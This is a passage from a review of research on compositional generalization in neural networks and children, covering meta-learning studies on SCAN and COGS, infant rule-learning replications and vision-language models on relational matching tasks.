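Both models date from 2024 and are small by late-2026 standards, so these scores don't show how well the strongest current models would do. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe current language models as still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Their remedy updates the idea behind least-to-most prompting. A surrounding program, or harness, keeps the full problem outside the model and lets the model write code that passes small pieces of it to fresh copies of itself, so each copy gets a short problem of a familiar kind. After training only on short tasks, a model in such a harness could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without one improved less. The tasks involved long documents rather than new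 words, but the result suggests that a model may be able to do every step of a problem and still fail at the whole. Willkomm and colleagues also saw this in meta-learned networks, which could apply each of several rules alone but failed to chain them.

### Compositional representations without compositional behaviour

Recent evidence contradicts Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that networks have no internal representations with parts. Such a lack would have explained all these failures. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks develop something like Smolensky's scheme of fillers and roles on their own. They replaced the networks' representations with artificial ones that followed the scheme exactly, and the networks' behaviour hardly changed, both in small networks and in seven large language models.

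McCoy and colleagues also edited the parts. They gave the language model GPT-OSS a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer, then changed its internal numbers so that "clever" moved from the doctor to the lawyer. The model continued as if it had read about a clever lawyer. Such edits worked about 90% of the time across several kinds of task.

Networks that represent "clever" and "doctor" as separate parts still fail to combine known words in new ways. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop these orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early system with a fixed embedding for each word. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, nothing would have moved its embedding into the right place, and the arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" would fail. The same thing happens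 to "jump". McCoy and colleagues leave open whether this possible explanation also applies to more complex networks such as transformers.

A network may also have a suitable representation that its output layer does not use. *Complexity Induction* (Abramov, 2026) trained an image network on coloured shapes, with a separate label for each of 12 combinations, such as "red-circle", but left two combinations out of training. The network recognised the other ten almost perfectly but never recognised the missing two. This is the JUMP problem again, because training had only lowered the probability of the two unused labels.

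Abramov then froze the rest of the network and retrained only its output layer, this time with partial credit for labels that shared a word, so that a red triangle counted slightly as a "red-circle". Accuracy on the missing combinations rose from zero to 77%. With a different pair of combinations missing, it rose to 41%, although the network still recognised only 10% of blue triangles. The partial credit supplied some of the missing information by indicating which labels were related. But the frozen part was trained without partial credit, so it must already have represented colour and shape separately enough for the new output layer to use them.

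## Can a network learn to combine new words through practice?

Ordinary training never requires a network to use "jump" in a phrase after seeing it only on its own, so the network gets neither an incentive to learn this skill nor practice at it. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, call this the problem of incentive and practice. The obvious remedy is to train the network on the test task itself, many times and with different words.

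In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network to combine new words using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They generated 100,000 small tasks, each with its own miniature language. Every language has four words for colours and three function words, which repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The rules for these words form a grammar that the network never sees. For each task, it sees only 14 study examples, which are phrases paired with rows of coloured circles, and has to produce the circles for 10 new phrases.

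Since the network reads the study examples along with each question, the loss depends on both:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *S*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the correct row of circles and *S* is the set of study examples. Ordinary training on SCAN uses the same formula without *S*. Because "dax" may be a colour in one task and a function word in the next, the network has to infer its meaning from *S*.

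The network also practises repeating the answers to the study examples, even though those answers are already in its input. When Willkomm and colleagues left this exercise out, accuracy on new questions fell from 95% to 69%.

The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, thousands of times fewer than even a small language model has. After training it, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and tested it on a language it had not practised.

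### Working out one item

These are six of the seven words in the test language. Lake and Baroni shuffled the words and colours for each participant, so this is just one version.

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| fep | Repeat the colour before it, three times in all |
| blicket | Put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it |
| kiki | Swap everything before it with everything after it |

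So "dax fep" is RED RED RED, "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN, and "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED. One of the questions was "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The study examples show that "kiki" applies last, after the other function words have done their work, much as addition comes after multiplication in arithmetic. The answer then takes three steps:

1. "Kiki" splits the phrase into "wif blicket dax" and "lug".
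2. "Wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "lug" gives BLUE.
3. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, which gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

A learner who applied "kiki" first would turn "dax kiki lug" into BLUE RED and then surround that with green, producing GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. Therefore, knowing what each word does is not enough to get the right answer.

The fourth colour word, "zup", has the same role as "jump" in SCAN: it appears only on its own in the study examples, but the questions use it in phrases. When Lake and Baroni trained the same transformer in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples, it got none of the 10 questions right in any of ten runs, even though they stopped training at whatever point gave the best test results.

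### People and the network on the same test

Lake and Baroni also gave this test to 25 adults recruited online. The adults learned each function word from two examples, then studied more complex phrases that combined the function words. The examples stayed on the screen during the questions, so nobody had to remember them. The session took 23 minutes on average.

The adults gave exactly the right row of circles 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the study examples. Random guessing would give the right two-circle answer 2.8% of the time, and the right longer answer far less often. The adults' scores leave out five people who failed attention checks. They also leave out 13% of the remaining answers, which came from people who hadn't reproduced the study examples in three attempts, so the scores show what adults can do once they have learned the examples.

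| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave every word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling, or picking each answer at random according to the probabilities it calculated. When it always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right, although this was the best of ten training runs.

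People and the network also made some of the same mistakes. Both sometimes treated a function word as the name of another colour, so that "dax fep" became red followed by some other colour. Both sometimes left the colours in their original order when "kiki" should have swapped them. Questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the network.

But Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make these mistakes. In training, 20% of the target answers imitated a human error, either a word-for-word translation or a rule with its two parts swapped. They chose 20% because people had been wrong about that often. The close match between 82.4% and 80.7% is therefore largely by design. On another set of questions, Willkomm and colleagues found that Lake and Baroni's network got 83.8% right when they sampled its answers, while a version trained only on correct answers got 92.6% right.

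The network describes people better when it imitates their errors. But Lake and Baroni also built a rule-based program that was given the correct grammar and made errors by the same procedure, and it predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

The network did better in a second experiment. Lake and Baroni showed 29 other adults seven phrases made of five invented words, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", and asked them to guess which coloured circles each phrase stood for. Because the adults had no examples to learn from, their answers would show what people expect of a language. Seventeen gave each word its own colour and put the colours in the order of the words. All but two gave a different answer to every phrase, which resembles the mutual exclusivity seen in children.

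Lake and Baroni trained networks on the answers of most of these adults and had them predict the answers of the rest. The networks predicted them much better than a rule-based program that had only the three main preferences built in (one colour per word, the same order, and different answers for different phrases). The networks could learn habits in people's answers that nobody had thought to program. The method is therefore useful for describing people's expectations, but it doesn't explain where they come from, because the networks learned them from people's answers.

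### Scores on SCAN and COGS

For the older tests, Lake and Baroni created practice tasks by shuffling the meanings of words in the training data. In SCAN, they shuffled the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", and separately shuffled the actions. For example, "walk twice" paired with WALK WALK might become "jump twice" paired with LOOK LOOK in one task and a different pair in the next. Each question came with ten study examples. At the test, the words had their real meanings again, and one of the study examples was always "jump" with the action JUMP.

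Shuffling removes both of the obstacles that defeated ordinary networks. The word "jump" now appears in many phrases during training, and the action JUMP appears in many sequences. The results improved enormously:

| Test | Errors with ordinary training | Errors with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
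| COGS, new words | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | – | 100% |
| COGS, new sentence structures | – | 100% |

The good scores depend partly on what Lake and Baroni knew about the languages. To shuffle words sensibly, they had to decide which ones belong together. In COGS, for example, they shuffled 406 common nouns, 103 names and two groups of verbs, keeping each word within its own group. Earlier researchers who built interchangeable words into their network's design had the same advantage. Lake and Baroni reasonably reply that a learner could plausibly discover such groups from the contexts in which words appear, and that they never told the network which word went with which symbol in the answer. Still, their network didn't have to discover the groups.

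The failures arose because shuffling words gives a network practice with new words but not with longer commands or deeper sentences, and the network improved only at what it had practised. Lake and Baroni give the same explanation. They say the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if its question differs from its study examples, but that meta-learning alone won't help a standard network when the whole task is of an unfamiliar kind. Irie and Lake add that a network trained to combine words probably won't combine things in a very different setting.

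### Combining functions when the order matters

The same method works with written descriptions of cars. Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, adapted the game in which preschoolers worked out how a car would look after passing behind two screens. In the new version, each unit of a car factory makes one change, but only to cars suitable for it. One unit might add a window to any car without one, a second might paint windows green, and a third might remove them.

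This makes the order important. A windowless car that goes through the first unit and then the second gets a green window. In the reverse order, the second unit has nothing to paint, and the car comes out with a plain window. If the third unit removes a window, the second can no longer paint it, and if the second paints the window first, the third still removes it. Preschoolers failed when both screens changed the same feature of the car, and here every pair of units changes the same part.

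The 117 adults first saw nine cars go through each unit. They then built the right car 95.4% of the time for single units and 86.8% for pairs, which they had never seen used together. The adults did about equally well on all kinds of order, although linguists had suggested that some are naturally easier to learn than others. When they made mistakes, they usually applied only one change or applied both in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues invited only people who did well on a screening quiz, so the average person might score lower.

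A transformer trained on 50,000 tasks with other changes from the same family scored 81.9% on a set of items where people scored 85.7%. Further training on people's answers, and on artificial answers with similar mistakes, raised its score to 88.6% and made its errors more like people's.

The network had never practised the particular changes in the test, so it must have learned them from the examples. But it had practised combining two changes in every kind of order that the test included. The experiment therefore confirms that practice can teach a network to combine new functions in familiar ways, and that the method isn't limited to rows of circles. It doesn't show whether a network that has practised combining two changes can combine three.

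### How new were the new languages?

High scores after meta-learning don't by themselves show that a network has learned to use rules. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) reported that meta-trained networks could do well on tasks built from compositional rules by relying on statistical patterns, while people used the rules.

During training, Lake and Baroni checked their network on 200 languages it hadn't practised. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new these languages were. They ignored which word stood for which rule, since "swap what comes before with what comes after" is the same rule whether the word for it is "kiki" or "lug". On this basis, 179 of the 200 languages had a combination of three rules that also occurred in the training tasks.

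Willkomm and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later published a much more thorough study. They retrained the transformer from scratch, and it answered 95.2% of the questions on the 200 languages correctly, close to the results of the original networks. They also counted more carefully and found that 178 of the languages reused a practised combination of rules, 21 combined practised rules in a new way, and only one contained a new rule. The questions were also mostly easy. In training, about three quarters used no more than one function word, and the test questions were very similar.

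The 95.2% result is still valid. It shows that the network can apply familiar rules to new words after a few examples, which is what "add jump" tests and what ordinary networks couldn't do. Harder questions are needed to test whether it can do more.

### Longer phrases and unfamiliar rules

Willkomm and colleagues tried longer phrases first. The network answered 98.4% of two-word questions correctly, but its accuracy fell steadily as the questions grew, to 64.5% with eight words. An older recurrent network with the same kind of training fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Their training had included questions of up to eight words, though most were short. Both networks could still reproduce at least 99% of the study examples. The decline also appeared when the language and the study examples stayed the same and only the questions got longer.

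The transformer's accuracy depended on how a question was split, as well as on its length. In seven-word questions about a rule like "kiki", it got 74–78% right when one of the two parts to be swapped was a single word, but only 36–51% when both parts had several words. A learner who had understood "swap everything before with everything after" might make more mistakes with longer phrases, but it is harder to see why the split should matter so much.

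The network did poorly beyond the range it had practised. It got 16.3% of nine-word questions right and less than 1% of ten-word questions. It almost always stopped after eight circles, even when the correct answer was longer. Adding study examples could also reduce accuracy, which fell from about 90% to 2% with 40 examples instead of the usual 14. The network had never practised on such a long input, and it could no longer even copy most of the examples.

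Goodale and Mascarenhas found similar limits with rules. They used the language that Lake and Baroni had given to people, but changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to give it just once, unchanged. Every rule in its training had produced between two and eight circles. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, though its training had included rules that produced three and five.

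Lake and Baroni had reported that their network could learn some rules that it hadn't practised. Willkomm and colleagues' results suggest that these are rules that keep the features shared by all the training tasks. On long rules made of familiar pieces in pairings that never occurred in training, the network got 95% of questions right, no worse than with practised pairings. But accuracy dropped sharply when they changed a shared feature. Every function word in training had come after the first word it applied to. With the function word at the start of the phrase, accuracy was 45% for words that apply to one colour and 13% for words that apply to two. With function words that apply to three colours, it was 34%.

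In one version, the study examples never showed "dax" on its own, but longer phrases made clear that it meant BLUE YELLOW. When given "dax" alone, the network always produced a single circle, even when it had reproduced every study example correctly. In training, a colour word had always meant one colour.

These results fit Lake and Baroni's warning about unfamiliar tasks, so they don't contradict the 2023 paper, but they show how narrow the range of familiar tasks is for the network. A child who has only heard adjectives before nouns might be puzzled by one that comes after, but an adult who reads "repeat once" in a list of instructions that goes up to "repeat eight times" would have little trouble understanding it.

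### Mistakes within the practised range

A more serious problem is that the network fails on some tasks that resemble the practised ones in every respect. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's study examples but replaced the complex question with 100 random alternatives. They tested the version of the network trained only on correct answers, giving it each question with every assignment of words to colours. It answered 51 of the questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

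They looked closely at one question, equivalent to "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" in the words used above. If "zup" means yellow, the answer is three yellows followed by RED YELLOW RED. The network was right for 46% of the assignments, although it did well on a question that differed only in its colour words. About a quarter of the answers would have been right if the words had been grouped differently, and another 30% were wrong under any grouping. Accuracy also depended on which colour the isolated word stood for, ranging from 16% for yellow to 62% for green, even though the colours are only labels.

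Lake suggested that the fixed order of the study examples might explain this finding. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, accuracy on the question rose from 46% to 64%. He was partly right, but the improvement also counts against the network, because the order of the examples has no bearing on what the words mean.

Woydt and colleagues had also found uneven results among the 200 languages. On the worst one, the network got only 41% of its answers right and kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". The only study example with "twice" also contained "three times", which makes the language hard but not impossible to learn. Some of the mistakes could have come from the network's training, which included imitated human errors. But Willkomm and colleagues found that the network trained only on correct answers did about as badly on this language.

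### Right on the parts, wrong on the whole

Willkomm and colleagues' most informative test used two function words in the same language. One worked like "kiki" and swapped what came before it with what came after. The other, called "tufa" here, kept the order unchanged. So "dax kiki wif" is GREEN RED, while "dax tufa wif" is RED GREEN. The study examples showed both words, separately and together, and the network reproduced every example correctly.

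The question then used "kiki" twice and "tufa" once, in "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup". The examples imply that "tufa" joins its neighbours before "kiki" swaps anything, so "dax kiki wif tufa lug" gives GREEN BLUE RED. The second "kiki" then swaps this with YELLOW, which produces YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

Willkomm and colleagues also tested the network on each step separately. For the second step, they gave it the result of the first in colour words, so it only had to do the final swap.

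| Question | Correct answer | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| First step: "dax kiki wif tufa lug" | GREEN BLUE RED | 100% |
| Second step: "wif lug dax kiki zup" | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 98.8% |
| Both steps: "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup" | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 0% |

The network failed all 5,000 questions of this kind. The length of the phrase can't be the reason, because the network was always right when the phrase had "kiki" in all three places. Mixing function words doesn't always make the network fail either. Its accuracy on the other mixed phrases with three function words ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%, except for one phrase that it almost always got wrong.

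The network may have answered wrongly because it grouped the words differently. Willkomm and colleagues checked that the study examples allow only one answer, but this holds only for someone who knows what kinds of grammar are possible. Still, a different grouping can't explain their own network's errors. In 80.5% of cases it reversed all four colours, giving YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED, as if "tufa" were another "kiki", and no grouping of the words gives that answer. A different grouping better explains the errors of Lake and Baroni's network trained only on correct answers. That network also got none of these questions right, but about 90% of its answers would have been correct under another grouping or another order of the rules. It seems to have learned what the two words did but not how they combine.

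The network had practised with rules of both kinds, phrases of this length and combinations of function words, so Lake and Baroni's warning doesn't apply to this failure. The failure is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a lack of systematicity, because the network can do each step separately but still can't answer the question that requires them all.

### What the failures refute

The results show that this amount and kind of practice doesn't make a network apply rules wherever they are relevant. The original networks, which Lake and Baroni released publicly, have the same weaknesses as the retrained one, so a bad training run didn't cause them. Willkomm and colleagues favour the explanation that the network fits new words into patterns it has practised, instead of working out the rules and applying them. As further evidence, they cite an experiment by Philipp Mondorf and colleagues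 with visual puzzles. When the training tasks no longer demonstrated combinations of two steps, accuracy on combinations of three fell from 87% to 21%.

Nobody has given people these questions, so the results don't refute the claim that the network is about as systematic as people. The adults in Lake and Baroni's study got about a fifth of the original questions wrong, so they would surely make mistakes on harder ones. Willkomm and colleagues accept that they haven't tested the comparison with people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and argue that anyone who claims human-like systematicity should have to check.

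They are probably right about the two-step question. An adult who can do both steps could write down GREEN BLUE RED and then swap it with yellow, and it is hard to imagine a whole group of adults never getting this right. But the network can't write down the first result. It must produce the final answer directly, and its answer to one question isn't available when it answers the next. A fairer comparison might require people to answer quickly and without notes, or allow the network to write out its steps.

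The results also don't show what larger networks could learn from more varied practice. Willkomm and colleagues found that doubling the network's width raised its score on the 200 languages by only about two percentage points, so size wasn't what limited it there. But they didn't try the two-step question on larger networks, or train any network on a much wider range of grammars. Adding two-step questions to the practice tasks might well fix this particular failure, but they object that this would give the network one more practised pattern, when the point is to work out a new combination from its parts. They suggest training on a wider range of tasks to see whether the failure disappears or just moves to some other combination.

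### Does childhood provide this kind of practice?

Lake and Baroni designed their method to model what adults can do, not how they acquired that ability, and they say that training on thousands of related grammars is not a plausible account of how children develop it. The amount of training alone rules it out. At the adults' pace of 23 minutes per language, going through all 100,000 languages once would take almost nine years of twelve-hour days, and the network went through them 50 times.

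Irie and Lake think the general principle may still apply to children. A child who hears "that's a zup" may soon hear "where's the big zup?" or "put the zup in the box", and has a good reason to understand. Each new word is then a small task: the child has to learn it quickly and use it in a phrase straight away. The researchers suggest that children get better at this through many such experiences. No one has to set up the tasks, and no one has to mark the answers because what happens next often shows whether a guess was right.

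Language models may get similar practice from ordinary text, such as a passage that introduces a new term and then uses it in a different phrase. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, which was trained on an enormous amount of such text, got only 58% right on Lake and Baroni's test. This counts against the idea that varied practice is enough, although GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its score is weak evidence about today's models.

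Russin and colleagues predict that if practice makes children better at combining words, older children should be better at it than younger ones. They think the evidence supports this, citing the preschoolers who could combine the effects of two screens and the nine-month-olds who failed a related test. The comparison is weak support, because the two tasks were quite different and infants only a month older passed another task. Older children also have better working memory, which Russin and colleagues say helps them learn from examples too. Better memory could produce the same improvement without any practice in combining words. Irie and Lake likewise say that the change could come from maturity, experience or both.

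The 12-month-olds who understood "padu duck" are harder for the practice account to explain. They knew only a handful of words, so they can't have had much practice at combining them. But they had been listening to speech for a year, and they may have practised combining things other than words, such as an object and what someone did to it. Without a measure of how much relevant practice an infant has had, we could make the account fit almost any result. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) accordingly describes the idea that people acquire compositionality through meta-learning as difficult to study, though it may still lead to specific predictions.

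The best evidence that practice can change how children learn words is still the experiment in which toddlers learned four names, each for things of the same shape, and then applied new names to things that shared a shape. However, that experiment concerned what a single word refers to, not how words combine. Irie and Lake knew of no network that had succeeded after practising on the kinds and amounts of tasks a child meets.

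## Can children and networks extend a word by relation alone?

A child who has learned "zup" as the name of an object can usually recognise the next zup because it looks like the first. Resemblance helps less with words for relations, such as "twice" and "same". A child who has heard "same" used for two cups has to apply it later to two songs, which may have nothing in common with the cups except that each pair matches.

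### Patterns in syllables

The best-known evidence that babies can extend a pattern to new items comes from an experiment with meaningless syllables. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues played 16 seven-month-olds about two minutes of synthesised syllables in groups of three. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". All of them then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while a light flashed beside the loudspeaker. An infant who had learned ABA should find "wo fe fe" more surprising and look at the light longer.

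Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer during the unfamiliar pattern. They couldn't have relied on which syllables tend to follow which, because the test syllables were new. Two more experiments, with 16 infants each, addressed other simple explanations. One used different syllables, so infants couldn't succeed by following the order of particular speech sounds. The other compared ABB with AAB, in case infants had only noticed whether a group contained a doubled syllable. Both gave similar results, and Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants can learn rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

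Larger studies have not found this effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment in four Dutch laboratories with the original recordings and six times as many infants.

| Experiment | Infants | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, ABA and ABB | 16 | 6.3 s | 9.0 s |
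| 1999, ABA and ABB with different syllables | 16 | 5.6 s | 7.35 s |
| 1999, AAB and ABB | 16 | 6.4 s | 8.5 s |
| Geambașu and colleagues, ABA and ABB | 96 | 6.52 s | 6.60 s |

These data were about three times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the Dutch infants may have attended to the sounds instead of their order because the English syllables were so new to them. Two of the four laboratories also had technical faults, but none found a difference close to the original one.

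Language background doesn't seem to be the answer, though. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no sign of learning. Age, testing method and hearing more than one language at home made no significant difference. *Brief Report* describes 86 of these infants who took the test twice, six months apart, and found no evidence that they had learned the pattern either time.

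Earlier research looked more promising. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found a fairly small average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Infants did better with things that mean something to them, such as speech, faces or pictures of dogs, than with abstract shapes or musical tones.

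Rabagliati and colleagues also checked whether the successes could be lucky results that got published. Results count as statistically significant when their p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect, is below 0.05. The significant p-values clustered near zero, whereas they would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if none of the effects were real. At least some of the positive results therefore seem genuine. But this check doesn't show how many failed experiments went unpublished, so the true average could still be lower than 0.25.

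The study by Visser and colleagues deserves more weight because they tested so many infants in one coordinated project and submitted their analysis plan for review in advance. It makes the claim about seven-month-olds look doubtful, but it doesn't show that infants can't learn such patterns, because looking time is an indirect measure and the infants had only two minutes to learn. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review a decade of these joint projects and conclude that larger samples alone can't fix the methods' limitations.

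If infants do learn such patterns, the choice of examples may matter. Geambașu and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which LouAnn Gerken gave nine-month-olds only four different ABA groups. The infants generalised the pattern when both syllables varied, as in "le di le", "wi je wi", "ji li ji" and "de we de", but not when the middle syllable was always "di". The size principle would predict this, since four examples with "di" in the middle would be a suspicious coincidence if any syllable could go there. But the larger studies now cast doubt on small experiments like this one.

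### Why a simple network fails to copy a 1

Marcus used the infants' results to argue against neural networks, but his argument doesn't depend on those results, because adults can certainly extend patterns to new items. His best-known example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers from training examples that all end in 0.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0010 | 0010 |
| Training | 0110 | 0110 |
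| Training | 1100 | 1100 |
| Test, typical person | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, network | 1111 | 1110 |

The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit. In a simple network without hidden units, the standard rule for changing the weight from input *i* to output *j* is

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = η (*t*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ) *a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the input, *y*ⱼ is the network's output, *t*ⱼ is the correct output, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. For the last input unit, *a*ᵢ is always 0 in training, so the weights from it never change. The correct last output is also always 0, so training only pushes that output towards 0. The network learns to copy a 1 in the first three places through other weights, which don't affect the last output. Hidden units don't remove the problem, because each output unit still has its own weights from the hidden units, and only its own errors change them.

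The same thing happens with syllables if each has its own unit. Marcus and colleagues found that a recurrent network of the time couldn't tell the two patterns apart in new syllables, because its training had never adjusted the weights for "wo" or "fe". Networks trained on SCAN had a similar problem with the action JUMP, because it was part of the correct output for only one training command.

The network's answer isn't unreasonable, because the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits every training example as well as "copy all four" does. But people find the second rule more natural, and a network of this design can't learn it from these examples.

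### How networks can represent "same"

Marcus's argument is strongest when each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit helps represent many items. A new syllable is then a new combination of units that training has already adjusted. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues used distributed representations to get networks to generalise "same" to new items. The embeddings in today's language models are also distributed.

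Distributed representations don't always avoid the problem. If one unit stands for a feature that never varies in training, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate at the start of a syllable, the same problem arises as with the last binary digit. In the second experiment from 1999, that feature was the same in all the syllables the infants heard first and varied only in the test.

It is possible, however, to build a network that recognises sameness in any two numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that compares two inputs, *x* and *y*, with two hidden units:

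*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *y* − *x*)

If *x* and *y* are both 7, both hidden units are 0. If *x* is 7 and *y* is 3, the first unit is 4 and the second is 0. The two units are equal only when the inputs are equal, whether or not those numbers appeared in training. The full network does this for two pairs of inputs. Its later layers then check whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain different ones.

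Geiger and colleagues specify the weights of this network instead of training it, so the example shows that a network can contain a general rule for "same", but not that training would produce one. Each hidden unit needs two weights of equal size and opposite sign, and training on the binary set would not create that arrangement for the last digit.

They use the example to explain how to test whether a network follows a particular rule. An experimenter changes the network's hidden values and checks whether its answer changes as the rule predicts. For instance, the experimenter can give the network two different numbers as its first pair, but replace the hidden values with those it produces for two equal numbers. If the network follows the rule, it should answer as if the first pair had been equal. Giving the right answers isn't enough to pass this test, because a network could do that by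 memorising them.

### When children choose the relation

A child may recognise a pattern without taking a new word to refer to it. Psychologists test this with a version of the relational match-to-sample task that uses words. A child might see a picture of three blue circles that are small, large and small, then a picture of three red triangles in the same size order, and hear each picture called a "dax". The child then chooses between two more pictures. The relational match shows green squares in the same size order. The object match shows circles and triangles from the examples, but their sizes follow a different pattern.

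Young children and apes tend to choose the object match. As children get older, they gradually come to prefer the relational match, a change psychologists call the relational shift.

Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner found that comparing examples can help children extend a new word by relation. They taught three- and four-year-olds invented names for arrangements of animals. Children who saw only one example usually extended the name to the same animals in a different arrangement. Children who compared two examples side by side were more likely to choose new animals in the same arrangement. Seeing the two examples one after the other didn't have the same effect.

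Comparison probably helps by showing which properties can't be essential. If two pictures have the same name but contain different animals, the name probably doesn't depend on the animals. The four-year-olds who learned "dajo" from two round fruits may have reasoned similarly when they chose the banana over the balloon.

Hearing a name for the relation can also help. In *Language helps children succeed on a classic analogy task*, Christie and Gentner used a simpler form of the task, in which children had to match a pair of identical pictures to another identical pair instead of a pair of different ones. The pairs had no pictures in common, so no object match could distract the children. Children under four still failed, even after some practice with feedback, but did better when the experimenters used a name for the relation. The shared name may have prompted them to look for what the pairs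 had in common.

These experiments show that comparison and names can help, but not that they cause the relational shift in everyday life. Older children also know more about relations and are better at ignoring a tempting alternative. Being able to switch between rules, which helped the children in Lagarrigue and Thibaut's experiment, could also make relational matches easier.

### The same choice for vision-language models

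Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave this kind of task to vision-language models, language models that also accept images. Each model was shown two pictures called, for example, "XXX", and had to choose which of two others was also an XXX. Each picture normally had three objects in a row. Their colours and sizes each followed one of five patterns, such as all the same or the first and last alike, giving 25 combinations. One of the two choices, the object match, used objects from both examples but had a different pattern.

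There were 729 such choices. Each model made every choice twice, with the two pictures swapped the second time, so a model that always chose the first picture would score 50%. The table shows how often five commercial models from late 2025 and early 2026 chose the relational match when they answered directly and when they were told to reason step by step.

| Model | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
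|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |

The two smaller models usually chose the object match when they answered directly, but not when they could reason first. In the written reasoning that Minegishi and colleagues examined, the models described the pattern the examples shared and then looked for it in the two choices.

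Minegishi and colleagues also tested three families of open models, whose internal workings researchers can examine. Larger models generally chose the relational match more often, but the increase was uneven in two of the families.

| Family | Relational choices, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 26%, 74%, 99.7%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 50%, 47%, 77%, 89%, 86% |
| InternVL3 | 50%, 49%, 29%, 54%, 100% |

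Minegishi and colleagues compare this increase to the relational shift in children. The comparison fits Gemma 4 best, since its smallest model mostly chose the object match. The smallest models in the other two families, unlike young children, showed no clear preference.

The pictures also affected the choices. When the number of objects in each picture rose from two to twenty, one InternVL3 model's rate of relational choices rose from 10% to 83%. Adding small random differences in colour and size reduced the rate for one Gemma 4 model from about 75% to about 50%, even though these differences were not meant to change which objects counted as red or small.

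In a harder version, the examples had only the number of objects in common. If the examples were three red squares and three blue triangles, the choice was between three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose by number 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. The second-largest Gemma 4 model chose by number only 57% of the time, although it had almost always chosen the relational match in the original task. So a model that extends names by one relation won't necessarily extend them by another.

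In the original task, the objects in each example all had the same shape, as did those in the relational match, but the object match mixed shapes. A model could therefore choose the relational match just because its objects were all the same shape. When Minegishi and colleagues removed this clue for six models, the models' scores changed by no more than two percentage points. But all six had scored at least 89% before, so the weaker models might still have been relying on shape.

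### Two competing circuits

To find out how the models chose, Minegishi and colleagues compared the numbers that each layer of a model computed for the four pictures. They measured whether the relational match or the object match was more similar to the examples. In two medium-sized Qwen3.5 models, the object match was closer in the early layers and the relational match was closer later on. The change came about 45% of the way through the smaller of the two and 30% of the way through the larger. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, the object match was closer at every layer.

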